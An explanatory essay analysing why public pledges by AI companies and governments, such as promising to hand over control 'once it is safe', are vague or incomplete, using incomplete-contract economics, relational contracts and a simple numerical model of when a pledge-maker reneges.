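# Vague and incomplete pledges by AI developers and governments

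## What a pledge says and what it leaves open

AI companies, and the governments that fund or regulate them, often announce what they will do if AI becomes very powerful. They promise to pause when the risks grow too high, to spread the gains widely, or to give other people a say in how AI is used. A pledge here means any public statement by a company or government that it will or will not do something later, whether or not a court could enforce it. Many pledges are so vague or incomplete that their makers could later do much as they liked and still claim to have kept their word.

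Here is one, invented for illustration:

> "Once it is safe, we will let humanity decide how this technology is used, for the broad benefit of all."

If a leading AI company published that sentence, it would commit itself to much less than most readers would think. They would conclude that the company does not intend to keep control of the technology for itself.

### Six elements

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a way to break such statements into parts. *A Grammar of Institutions* treats rules and norms as sentences with five slots: who must act, whether the act is compulsory, forbidden or allowed, the act itself, the conditions, and an "or else". According to *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a paper comparing their scheme with others, the "or else" is what separates a rule from a norm, apart from some minor criteria.

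It helps to check a promise to the public for six things: who must act, what they must do, what event makes the action due (the trigger), the deadline, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens if they have not. An ordinary car loan has all six. The borrower must pay a fixed sum, signing the loan triggers the obligation, each instalment has a due date, a court settles disputes, and the lender takes the car if the borrower stops paying.

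Even "we", which looks like the firmest word in the invented pledge, leaves a gap, because the company can sell its models or move them into a new firm, and the new owner never made the pledge. The pledge also promises to "let humanity decide", but eight billion people have no procedure for deciding anything together, so somebody has to choose one, and the pledge leaves that choice to the company. The company could arguably keep its promise by running an online poll with four options, all drafted by its own staff and all leaving it in charge of the servers. "For the broad benefit of all" adds little, since the company could benefit everyone by giving them a free but weak version of the system while keeping the strong version for itself.

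The pledge takes effect "once it is safe", but it includes no test or threshold for safety. A company can therefore call its system safe when it wants to proceed, or point to another unsolved problem when it would rather wait. Because there is no deadline, waiting never breaches the pledge. Nobody is assigned to judge whether the system is safe, so in practice the company that made it decides, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge.

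The company could therefore betray what readers took the pledge to mean while keeping to its words. Ten years from now, it could be running the system in-house and selling what it produces, while the chief executive announces each January that safety research has gone well but has some way to go. The company, rather than humanity, would have spent those years deciding how to use the technology, which is the power readers thought it had given up. It would not have broken the pledge, because the condition would never have been met.

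### Vague, ambiguous, incomplete

People tend to call all of this "vague". Three different defects are at work, though, and they call for different repairs.

A term is vague when no clear boundary separates what satisfies it from what does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. This is an absolute borderline case, because no investigation will settle the question. In a relative borderline case, the doubt comes only from the method of checking. For example, a boy may look borderline obese, but his mother can settle the question by calculating his body mass index.

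Whether a system is "safe" may be unclear because facts are missing or because the word is vague. Testers can try to measure whether a model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. Suppose they find that it gives real help in one attempt out of two hundred. Further measurement will not settle whether the system is safe, because the word "safe" sets no threshold for how often a model may give such help.

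Someone can draw a sharp line for a vague word, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The sharp cut-off is a new convention, which other people may or may not find sensible. So if the company announces in year six that "safe" means passing its own internal tests, it is choosing one of the many lines the word allows, not reporting what the pledge meant all along. *When It Is Vague What Is Vague*, a chapter on legal interpretation, says that in law "vagueness implies discretion". A judge has that discretion in court, but where there is no judge, whoever made the pledge has it.

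A word or phrase is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Child" can mean anyone's offspring, of any age, or a young person. In the invented pledge, "this technology" might mean the company's current system, or it might mean advanced AI in general, including everything the company builds later. A speaker can make the intended meaning clear in a few words, without using any of them in an unusual sense. That ease also makes ambiguity tempting to exploit, since a company can plausibly say years later that it meant only the model it was selling when it made the pledge.

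A pledge can be broad without being vague, and breadth does little harm by itself. "We will switch off every data centre we own on 1 January 2030" is a sweeping promise, but there would be very little dispute the next day about whether it had been kept.

A pledge is incomplete when it does not specify what to do in some situations that may arise. In the standard example, from the economist Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), a hypothetical power plant sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the parties cannot list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it.

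The invented pledge has gaps of this kind, which defining its words would not close. It doesn't specify what happens if humanity splits 51 to 49 or a rival releases a similar system first, or what the company may do with the system before it is safe. The company will settle these questions because it holds what economists call residual control, the right to decide whatever the text leaves open.

Economists use the word "incomplete" more loosely than this. Hart counts poor wording and ambiguity as forms of incompleteness, and the French economist Jean Tirole admits that the literature has no clear definition. But in *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Tirole observes that many contracts are "vague or silent" on key features. It helps to separate the two, because a drafter can fix a vague word by defining it but has to add a clause where the contract is silent. Tirole's examples of loose drafting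 include the US State Department's task of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", wording that could also appear on an AI company's website.

Tirole lists the usual excuses for gaps: the parties could not foresee what would happen, there were too many possibilities to write down, or a court could not have checked the facts. He is wary of the first excuse, since people who cannot describe a future event can often foresee roughly what it will be worth to them. This seems right for AI. No company can specify today what a dangerous system will look like in 2035, but it can foresee quite well that it will be the one holding the system if it builds one.

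### Observable and verifiable

Even a precise pledge does little if nobody can tell whether its maker has kept it. A pledge is observable if outsiders can see whether it was kept, and verifiable if someone could prove this to a court or other judge. Tirole gives an example of something observable but not verifiable, in which a research unit and its client can both see whether the unit's invention is good, but no court can establish whether it is.

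"We will publish our test results by 1 March" is both observable and verifiable, because anyone can check whether the results were published by that date. "Our researchers will always put safety ahead of speed" is neither, at least for people outside the organization. A pledge like "we will consult the public in good faith" can be observable without being verifiable. Everyone who took part may know that the consultation was a sham because the decision had already been made, yet have no evidence to show a judge.

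Verifiability also depends on who holds the evidence. Bull and Watson (2000), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, model a contract dispute in which the parties choose which documents to hand over, and their incentives to disclose limit what a court can enforce. An AI developer holds most of its own evaluation results and internal messages, so a pledge about them may be verifiable in principle but remain unproved for as long as the developer withholds them.

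Some theorists think economists make too much of this. They argue that if two parties both know a fact, a well-designed contract can usually get them to reveal it, for instance by letting one challenge the other's claim and fining whoever turns out to be wrong. Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that works this way. The dispute hardly arises for public pledges, because such a scheme needs two parties who have agreed to its rules and a pledge usually has only one.

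### Three kinds of AI pledge

Pledges by AI developers and governments fall roughly into three groups, and each group tends to have a different weak point.

Pledges of restraint are promises not to do something profitable, such as training or releasing a model. For example, OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Such pledges are nearly always conditional, so their effect depends mostly on what triggers them. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' commitments, favors conditions because they let companies make commitments despite disagreement about how dangerous AI is. A company can commit to a particular response if specified warning signs appear, or promise to act if it is assured that every other leading developer will too. The site also recommends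 that companies distinguish plans from binding commitments. A plan describes what a company expects to do, and the company can drop it without breaking its word.

Pledges to share benefits are usually weakest in the action they promise. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and adds under the heading of universal prosperity: "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." Nobody can hold the company to this statement, because it expresses only what OpenAI wants. Even if "will" replaced "want", the sentence would contain no amount, recipient or date.

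Some pledges promise to share decisions about AI. In the same agenda, OpenAI promises to "resist" the technology's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few". This only commits OpenAI to trying, so it could keep its word even if power became concentrated. Shubham (2026), in *"AI should not concentrate power in a few hands," says Sam Altman*, reported in April that OpenAI also aims to ensure that decisions about AI's development do not rest with a few organisations. But the principles behind that report, *Our principles*, include a section on adaptability that allows OpenAI to update its positions, and allows for periods when it might "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". To its credit, the company also promises there to be open about when, how and why its principles change, which outsiders have some chance of checking.

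Some pledges to share decisions postpone them until after the transition to advanced AI. The maker proposes to get through the dangerous period first and leave contested questions of value for later, such as how to divide an enormous new surplus or what people owe to animals, future generations and perhaps AI systems. The invented pledge is of this type. There is a decent case for waiting, since a company shouldn't settle moral questions in a hurry. But when the time comes to keep the pledge, its maker may be more powerful than anyone who might want to enforce it.

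### Why the promise is easier to make than to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the best plan to announce today is not the one its maker will want to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams there. People can see that once the houses are up, protecting them will be the better policy, so they build anyway. Patents have the same structure and are closer to the AI case. Before an invention exists, a government does well to promise the inventor a monopoly, but once it exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. The problem arises even when the policymaker weighs the whole future and wants what society wants, as Kydland and Prescott's does. A pledge to hand over control of advanced AI follows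 the same pattern. Its maker benefits early, from idealistic recruits, patient regulators and rivals who feel less need to race. It has to keep the promise only after it has won, when doing so means giving up the most valuable thing it owns.

Kydland and Prescott were writing about governments and economic policy, so applying their argument to AI companies is an inference. A company that breaks its word loses the trust of staff and customers, which matters while it still needs them but matters less as its lead grows. In an example from Hart, a manager who cannot meet a debt payment offers the investor part of the $100 that the business will earn next year, its last. The investor sells the assets for $60 today instead, because next year he will have no leverage over her and she can keep all the money. The public may have no assets it can sell in this way while it waits for an AI company to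 keep a promise about what happens after the transition.

Vague pledges also hurt honest developers. If a developer's audience knows that a promise will be expensive to keep, it can't tell on the day of publication whether the pledge is sincere. A sincere developer therefore has a reason to want terms that it couldn't later explain away.

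## How an incomplete pledge lets its maker renege and claim compliance

Someone has to decide whatever a pledge leaves open. Since the 1980s, economists have studied who makes such decisions under business contracts, and they usually conclude that it is the owner of the asset in question. Extending their work from business contracts to AI pledges is an inference.

### The owner decides

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, examine why a firm would buy its supplier instead of signing a contract with it. They call the rights that a contract spells out specific rights. All other rights over an asset are residual rights, which belong to its owner. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract has no clause about a second run, so the owner of the printing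 press decides whether it happens.

The printer promised only the first run, so he can refuse another, or ask a much higher price for it, without breaking his promise. An AI company that owns its models and data centres is in a similar position. Suppose it has pledged to share its system's benefits with everyone, and must then decide whether "everyone" includes the citizens of a hostile state. The pledge doesn't settle the question, so the company decides, and it can claim to have kept its word either way.

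In Grossman and Hart's model, a profitable second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. Each side first invests in ways that a contract can't specify, such as a manager's effort. Once the uncertainty clears, the two sides, who know the same facts, bargain at no cost and always reach an efficient deal. Ownership affects how they divide the gain, because the printer can threaten to leave the press idle. The harm is that a publisher who expects to lose much of the gain will put less work into the book beforehand.

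Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduce residual control to one power, the owner's ability to keep others from using the asset. They imagine a chef, a skipper and a rich customer on a luxury yacht. For 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the customer and nothing to anyone else, but nobody can write a long-term contract. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the customer to agree. The three split the 240 equally, so the chef would get only 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the customer, because other skippers are easy to find. The chef then gets 120, which covers the cost.

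Anyone who gives something up because of an AI company's vague pledge can end up in a weak bargaining position. For example, a small country might cancel its own public AI programme because a company has promised "broad access" to its models. Ten years later, the country could have no programme and no agreed price, and need the company's permission to use the models. The access it gets would then depend much more on how well it can bargain than on what its ministers thought "broad" meant.

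Hart and Moore also find that people who need an asset for their work tend to act partly in its owner's interest, since they will have to bargain with the owner later. This could matter for pledges, because many of the people best placed to notice a breach, such as outside researchers who study a company's models, depend on that company for access.

A company would have difficulty binding itself to use its discretion only for good. If it could say exactly when it would and wouldn't use that discretion, it could have put that in the pledge. Grossman and Hart describe a similar difficulty for a firm that buys another. The new owner can't commit to intervening only in selected cases, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify in advance.

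### Control that passes on a signal

A contract can also move control from one party to another when a specified event occurs. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about profit, while the entrepreneur also gets nonmonetary benefits from the project. They can't agree in advance on every future decision, so they agree on who will decide. One of the paper's main results concerns when control should depend on how the project turns out. Under ordinary debt, for example, the entrepreneur runs the business while she keeps up the payments, and the lender takes control if she defaults.

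In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) recalls that he and his coauthor first built their model on a difference of opinion, with the entrepreneur more optimistic than the investor about risky investments. The entrepreneur wanted to keep control in the situations where they would disagree most, and was willing to give it up where they would disagree less. Colleagues almost unanimously advised against this approach, so the published version relies on the entrepreneur's private benefits instead.

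The discarded version may fit AI better. A developer can sincerely believe its system is safe while most outsiders think it is dangerous. If the developer behaves like that entrepreneur, it will readily agree to give up control in cases where everyone would make the same decision, but insist on keeping discretion in the disputed cases, where a handover would change the decision.

There is some evidence that businesses use such arrangements. Bolton cites a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, which found common clauses consistent with the model. But *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only under an additional condition, so the theory doesn't prove that conditional control is always best.

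Debt works as a way to transfer control largely because a missed payment is easy to prove and a lender is waiting to take over. When a developer or government pledges to let humanity decide "once it is safe", a breach is not easy to prove and no one is waiting to take over.

Bolton also describes later models in which a borrower may default either because she has run out of cash or because she can pay but expects to get better terms by refusing. Economists call the second case a strategic default. An AI developer that says its system is still too dangerous to hand over may be right, or it may be making a similar strategic refusal. Without a test for safety, outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

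### Promises that no court enforces

People often keep promises that no court could enforce because they value their future dealings with each other. Economists call these informal agreements relational contracts. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) shows that such a contract survives only if each party's short-run gain from reneging is less than the long-run value of the relationship to that party.

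In Baker and colleagues' model, a firm promises its supplier a bonus for good work. Both can see the quality of the work, but a court can't verify it. The firm pays because it wants good work next year too. Even relationships with detailed contracts depend on such understandings. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. Watson goes further in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, writing that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement".

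When a firm has promised a supplier a bonus, its temptation to renege depends on who owns the goods the supplier makes. If the firm owns them, it can refuse to pay the bonus and still use the goods. If the supplier owns them, a firm that refuses the bonus still has to buy the goods, for at least the price they would fetch elsewhere. An AI company that has promised to share its model resembles the firm that owns the goods, because it still has the model after breaking the promise.

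Some economists call these agreements "implicit contracts". Baker and colleagues avoid the term because it suggests vagueness, when in practice the parties often need to understand their agreement clearly. With no court to interpret the agreement, the parties have to recognize a breach themselves before they can react to it.

But clear wording also has a weakness. *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* (Bolton, 2019) reproduces part of a 1996 article by the economist Benjamin Klein, whose best-known example is a 1919 deal in which General Motors agreed to buy all its closed metal car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The exclusivity clause protected Fisher, which had to invest in machinery of little use for other customers. The price was Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 per cent.

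Demand for cars then rose sharply. According to Klein, Fisher realized that it would earn 17.6 per cent on any extra spending on labour and transport, so it used far more labour than it needed and put its plants a long way from those of General Motors, which eventually bought the company. Fisher had followed the terms of the contract but defeated the purpose for which both sides signed it.

An AI company could also evade a precise pledge. If it had promised an outside safety review before every "major release", defined as a new version number, it could replace the model without changing the number and skip the review. This risk is one reason careful drafters sometimes leave terms loose.

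Klein explains such episodes with what he calls the self-enforcing range, the range of business conditions in which each side stays honest because it would lose more from a ruined relationship than it would gain by exploiting the contract. When the car market boomed, Fisher's gain from exploiting the contract exceeded what it stood to lose.

### A small model

Simple arithmetic brings these ideas together. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

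A company has made a pledge and the time has come to keep it. If it reneges, it gains G. Observers such as staff, customers, investors and regulators may then judge it to be in breach, which happens with probability q. If they do, the company loses L, which covers everything their reaction costs it. If they accept its claim to have complied, it loses nothing. The expected loss from reneging is therefore q times L, and a company that cares only about these amounts keeps its pledge only if

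qL ≥ G.

Suppose a company gains G = 100 by reneging on a pledge and loses L = 300 if observers recognize the breach. Under precise wording, the probability q that they recognize it is 0.9, so the expected loss is 270 and the company keeps its pledge. Under vague wording, q is 0.2 and the expected loss is 60, so the company reneges and comes out 40 ahead on average. It also keeps its reputation four times out of five, because observers accept its explanation.

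Now suppose that the company has won the race to build advanced AI and no longer depends much on anyone's trust, so L falls to 80. Even if every observer recognized the breach, the company would lose 80 and gain 100.

| | L = 300 (before winning) | L = 80 (after winning) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording, q = 0.9 | Expected loss 270: keeps the pledge | Expected loss 72: reneges |
| Vague wording, q = 0.2 | Expected loss 60: reneges | Expected loss 16: reneges |

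In this model, wording affects behaviour only through q, and because q is multiplied by L, it has no effect when L is zero. A campaign for tighter language can therefore win all the wording it wants without changing what the company does, if by then nobody can penalise the company for a breach.

The wording doesn't have to be perfect, though. With G at 100 and L at 300, the company keeps its pledge once q reaches one third, so raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 changes its decision. Raising q further to 0.9 only adds a margin of safety, which is useful if L is likely to shrink. Under the precise wording, the company keeps its pledge as long as L is at least about 111, compared with 500 under the vague wording.

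Precise wording also can't raise q much if the facts stay hidden. To find a breach, observers have to learn what the company did and then agree that it broke the pledge. Suppose the text is so clear that they would agree nine times out of ten, but the company controls the test results and the facts come out only three times in ten. Then q is 0.9 times 0.3, or 0.27, and the expected loss is 81, which is too small to stop the company from reneging.

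Under vague terms, observers will sometimes condemn a company that kept its word, which the model has so far assumed never happens. The loose wording that helps a company excuse reneging also makes it harder for a company that complied to avoid suspicion. Suppose observers condemn 20 per cent of companies that renege and 15 per cent of those that comply. With L at 300, the expected loss is 60 for reneging and 45 for complying. Complying therefore reduces a company's expected loss by only 15, which is less than the 100 it could gain by reneging.

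Outside the model, wording may affect L as well. Bolton's colloquium paper quotes a 2008 article in which Hart and Moore argue that a written contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. People may well react more angrily when a company breaks a plain promise than when it fails to do something they had only hoped for. But their anger does the company little harm if they have no way to act on it.

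The drop in L is also foreseeable, so a sincere company can prepare for it. While the race is still open, the company could transfer something valuable to an independent trustee, who would have to give it to the public if the company reneged. The loss from reneging would then no longer depend on how much the company needs anyone's goodwill after it has won.

### Does the future have to be describable?

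*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) argues that contracts are incomplete because the parties may be unable to describe future situations in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. An AI developer could easily give the same excuse for an incomplete pledge about AI in 2035. The theory of incomplete contracts has well-known critics, and their objection is relevant to this excuse.

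Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, reply that the parties' inability to specify physical details in advance need not matter if they can foresee what they stand to gain or lose. Models of incomplete contracts already assume that the parties can attach probabilities to their possible payoffs, since otherwise they couldn't work out who should own what. The parties can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

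Tirole shows how his research unit and its client could contract for an invention they can't describe because it doesn't exist yet. They lodge a contract with a court or an arbitrator. The unit will later describe a technique of its choice, and the client will either accept it at a price fixed at the start or turn it down and pay nothing. They also agree to make no other deal. The unit therefore earns nothing from a useless technique, and the client has to pay to get a good one.

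Contracting is harder when the price depends on what the good is worth to the buyer, because the buyer can lie about that. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sets out a scheme of challenges and fines. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer, who claims 60 in order to pay less. The seller knows the truth and challenges him. The buyer must pay a fine at once, then choose between walking away and taking the good for 80. A buyer who valued it at 60 would walk away, but this one would rather take it, which proves that he lied. If he had walked away, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have paid a fine twice as large. Sellers therefore challenge only buyers who lie, and buyers do best to tell the truth.

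Hart and Moore answered in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with an argument that, as Maskin describes it, relies on the parties being able to renegotiate. The seller's fine has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would walk away just to collect it. But just before the seller pays, he and the buyer would both rather split the money than give it to a stranger. If the buyer expects a good share, he may again have a reason to make an honest challenge fail. Hart and Moore, and separately the economist Ilya Segal, built models with so many possible situations that schemes like this leave the parties no better off than they would be without a contract.

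Maskin answers that objection too, by replacing the fixed fine with a gamble. A seller whose challenge fails could be equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or to receive it from him. The buyer gains nothing on average, so he has no reason to sabotage an honest challenge, but a seller who dislikes risk will still want to avoid the gamble. Maskin and Tirole also question whether parties determined not to renegotiate would be unable to stop themselves. Maskin doesn't claim that anyone signs contracts like his. He accepts that real people may be unable to forecast their payoffs so well, and suspects that the limits of human reasoning could explain why contracts are incomplete better than indescribable events do.

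Maskin and Tirole argue that fines can make up for gaps in a contract. Even if they are right, usually nobody can collect such fines from the maker of a public pledge, so the pledge's gaps remain.

The maker of an incomplete pledge may say that nobody could have foreseen how the technology would develop. That is a fair reason to leave out engineering details, but a poor one for leaving out who gets what share or who decides. A company could, for example, promise a tenth of its annual profits above $50 billion to a named fund without mentioning any technology.

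If the client and the research unit in Tirole's example can renegotiate, the client can secure at least half the value of an invention, whatever the two agreed at the start. It can always behave as if the unit had invented nothing valuable, and the contract provides no way to detect this. A company that has promised to hand over control "once it is safe" can similarly behave as if it isn't yet safe. The company may do better than Tirole's client, who has to strike a new bargain to get the invention, because it already has the system and can go on using it.

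### What a public pledge lacks

The theory assumes several things that a public pledge often lacks, most importantly a second party. Changing a contract normally requires the consent of both sides, but a company can usually rewrite its public pledge alone and announce the new version on its website. Renegotiation causes problems in the theory, but it would be an improvement for the public, because the company would have to ask for the public's consent before changing the pledge.

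The public's absence from the bargaining also undermines the most reassuring result in Grossman and Hart. They find that the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever owns the asset, because they can bargain at no cost once the facts are known. Some economists doubt this even for ordinary firms. Gibbons (2021), in *Deals That Start When You Sign Them*, quotes Oliver Williamson's complaint that Grossman, Hart and Moore "vaporize ex post maladaptation", meaning that they assume away the possibility that the parties adapt badly when circumstances change. The public can't negotiate with an AI company and pay it to reverse a bad decision, so the decision may stand.

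An investor who has put money into a business can refuse to put in more. Bolton describes a model he built with David Scharfstein in which a firm repays its old loan because it needs a new one to keep operating. Most members of the public, by contrast, give an AI company nothing in return for its pledge and have nothing to withhold if it reneges. Engineers can leave, however, and governments can refuse contracts or permits, so a pledge these groups insist on may be worth more than the same pledge made to humanity.

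Public pledges also usually lack an agreed remedy, unlike a loan contract, which specifies what the borrower owes and what the lender may seize. The penalty for breaking a pledge depends on what thousands of people separately decide to impose. A customer who cancels a subscription in protest loses a useful product and barely reduces the company's revenue, so he has good reason to leave the protesting to others. L could therefore be much smaller than the outrage would suggest.

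Relational contracts need no court to enforce them, but they may not work for a handover of control over advanced AI. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, the parties deal with each other repeatedly, and either live forever or never know which year will be the last. A handover might happen only once, and the company would know when it was coming.

The company could close some of these gaps by putting the same promise into a contract with a government, a foundation or its own employees, with a stated penalty for breach. The other party would then have standing to complain, and a reason to read the wording closely before signing.

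## Why careful drafters sometimes choose vague terms

Even a second party who reads every line of an agreement may want to leave some of it vague. When one company buys another, the lawyers negotiate whether the buyer must use "best efforts" or "reasonable best efforts" to complete a task, but they define neither phrase. In *Collaborative Intent*, Hwang (2022) asks why companies with the money and skill to write better contracts don't. Economists and legal scholars have found several respectable reasons, and an AI company could use any of them to defend a vague pledge.

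### Room to respond

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that vague obligations are often "an essential feature of a well-designed contract". If a court can't verify part of what one side does, the best contract may also leave out things the court could easily check.

An invented example shows how this works. An AI developer is selling a system to a government ministry. The developer first tests the system, either carefully or carelessly, and the ministry then places a large or a small order. The ministry's engineers can see how good the testing was but couldn't prove it to a judge, whereas anyone can prove the size of an order. Careful testing costs the developer 20. A large order brings it 100 and a small one brings it 50. The ministry's gains depend on both choices:

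| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful testing | 60 | 30 |
| Careless testing | −40 | 10 |

Suppose the contract fixes a large order. The developer gets 100 if it tests carelessly and 80 if it tests carefully, so it tests carelessly and the ministry loses 40. If the contract fixes a small order, the developer again tests carelessly to save money, and the ministry gains only 10. If the contract instead lets the ministry choose the size later, the ministry will place a large order after careful testing and a small one after careless testing, because those choices serve it best. The developer foresees this and tests carefully, since it then gets 80 rather than the 50 it would get from careless testing and a small order. Leaving the order size out of the contract, even though a court could have checked it, makes both sides better off than fixing a small order would.

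Sanga (2017), in a paper also called *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, notes that in a single deal the effect generally disappears if both sides act at the same time, because neither can respond to the other's actions.

Much of this fits AI well, since outsiders can rarely prove how careful a developer was. But the argument supports leaving the ministry's side of the bargain open, so that the ministry can respond to the developer's behaviour. It is not a reason for the developer to be vague about its own checkable duties, such as publishing test results by a certain date.

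A developer can sometimes use this argument to defend its own vague terms. Suppose it promises wide access to its models but keeps a general right to cut off people who misuse them. A complete list of forbidden uses would show a malicious customer exactly how far he could go. Because the developer needs to influence other people's conduct, some discretion over whom to cut off is reasonable, but that wouldn't justify discretion over whether to provide access at all.

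### The use of an expensive lawsuit

A material adverse change clause lets the buyer of a company abandon the purchase if something seriously damages the business between signing and closing. Lawyers negotiate these clauses at length and still leave "material" undefined. They could specify a number instead, such as a 20 per cent fall in revenue, which would be cheap to prove. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, show that the undefined word can work better because it is expensive to litigate.

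In one example, a business is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. Before closing, the seller can spend $40 million on things a court would struggle to check, such as staff morale and customer relations. If she doesn't, a shock will certainly halve both values. The spending is worthwhile because it costs $40 million and prevents a $50 million loss in the value of the business to the buyer.

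If the buyer has to close the deal whatever happens, the seller receives the same price either way and keeps the 40. The buyer foresees this and won't pay more than 50.

Choi and Triantis next let the buyer leave if an index, such as the share price, is low. The index is accurate three times in four. At a price of 100, a seller who invests nets 60. If she doesn't invest, there is still a one-in-four chance that the index will be high and the buyer will have to pay 100. Otherwise the two renegotiate and she gets 50. She averages 62.5 by not investing, so she doesn't invest. She would invest only at a price of at least 103.33, which is more than the business is worth to the buyer.

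Under a vague clause, the seller can sue a buyer who refuses to close. A lawsuit costs each side 25, and the court decides correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so litigation is more expensive and less accurate than the index. After a shock, a seller who sues has a 40 per cent chance of making the buyer pay 100 for a business now worth 40 to her. Winning would gain her 60, so the chance is worth 24, just less than the cost of suing. She therefore doesn't sue, the buyer pays 50, and she would have been better off investing.

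| Contract, at a price of 100 | Seller nets if she invests | Seller nets if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer must close | 60 | 100 |
| Buyer may leave if the index is low | 60 | 62.5 |
| Buyer may leave after a "material adverse change" | 60 | 50 |

Choi and Triantis claim only that vagueness can have this effect, and they don't compare it with other remedies. The effect depends on how the cost of a lawsuit compares with the amount at stake. If suing cost 20 instead of 25, a seller who had neglected the business would expect to gain 4 by going to court, and the clause would no longer deter her.

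More importantly for AI, their numbers imply that a seller who had invested would also expect to lose money by suing. She would have to spend 25 for a 60 per cent chance of gaining 20, which is worth 12. In the example she never needs to sue, because the buyer wants a healthy business and has no reason to abandon the deal. But an AI company that has promised to give up control of a valuable system has a strong reason to back out. If challenging the company is expensive, even people with good complaints won't do it, and they usually couldn't sue over a public pledge anyway.

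A vague exit clause can also help a seller show that her business is sound. In Choi and Triantis's example, sellers know whether their business has hidden problems, but the buyer doesn't. A sound business is worth 100 to him and an unsound one 60. With an unconditional contract, he has to reject four out of five offers at 100 to discourage sellers with hidden problems from asking that price. If he can leave when the index is low, he has to reject only one in five. Choi and Triantis argue that a vague clause works better still. On their figures, a seller who had hidden problems from the buyer would expect to lose 5 by suing him if he walked away, so she gains nothing by pretending her business is sound.

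A developer that is confident in its safety work could send a similar signal by letting a government customer cancel a contract if the system's risks "materially increase", with a court to hear any dispute. That offer would be riskier for a careless developer. But a careless developer loses nothing by pledging to pause if risks become "unacceptable" when the developer itself decides what is acceptable, so the public can't use that pledge to tell careful developers from careless ones.

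### Deciding now or deciding later

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance, while a standard leaves someone to judge that afterwards. Scott and Triantis, in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), give the example of a contract for a widget. If the widget must weigh ten pounds, a court only has to decide which side's evidence about the weight to believe. If the widget must be of "merchantable quality", the court also has to decide how much the weight matters and which other features matter.

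Vague terms cost less to write than precise ones but more to enforce. Hwang recounts a formula from Richard Posner for the total cost of a contract. It adds the cost of negotiating and drafting to the expected cost of a lawsuit, which is the probability of a lawsuit times the cost of the suit and any judicial error. If spelling out a clause would take $200,000 of lawyers' time, and leaving it vague carries a one per cent chance of a $10 million dispute, the vague version is cheaper because the expected cost of the dispute is $100,000.

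This argument works best for clauses that will probably never matter. Choi and Triantis make this point about material adverse change clauses, and court decisions long supported it. No Delaware court found that such a change had occurred until 2018, when, as *Collaborative Intent* recounts, one released the German company Fresenius from a $4.75 billion agreement to buy the drug manufacturer Akorn. But when an AI company promises to hand over control "once it is safe", the handover is the purpose of the pledge, so the company can't excuse its vagueness by saying that the matter was unlikely to come up.

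Vague terms also allow people to use what they learn later. Scott and Triantis argue that drafters should write precise terms where the best measure of performance is unlikely to change with events, and vague ones where it is likely to. Their argument is probably the best defence of a word like "safe". Nobody can say with much confidence which test will best reveal a dangerous system in ten years, and a company that commits to today's test may later pass it with a system that is obviously dangerous.

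When a term is vague, someone must later choose how to test whether it was met. In Scott and Triantis's account of contracts, a court chooses after both sides have argued for the measures that favour them. A developer or government that makes a public pledge keeps control over whatever the pledge leaves open, so it would choose the measure alone. It would probably seldom choose one that it failed.

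The legal scholar Louis Kaplow helped develop this way of comparing rules with standards in a 1992 article on which Scott and Triantis draw. He argued that a standard has the advantage when a rule would have to cover many different circumstances, because such a rule is expensive to write. A rule becomes more attractive when the same situation keeps recurring, because its author pays once for wording that settles many cases. Rasmusen (2001) similarly argues in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* that a retailer with a thousand customers can spread the cost of a detailed contract over all of them.

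AI developers release new models repeatedly, so they have little reason to be vague about what testing comes before a release. A vague standard makes more sense for a handover of control, which might happen only once and in circumstances nobody has seen before. The choice of who judges whether the standard has been met then matters more, because there will be no earlier cases to show what it means.

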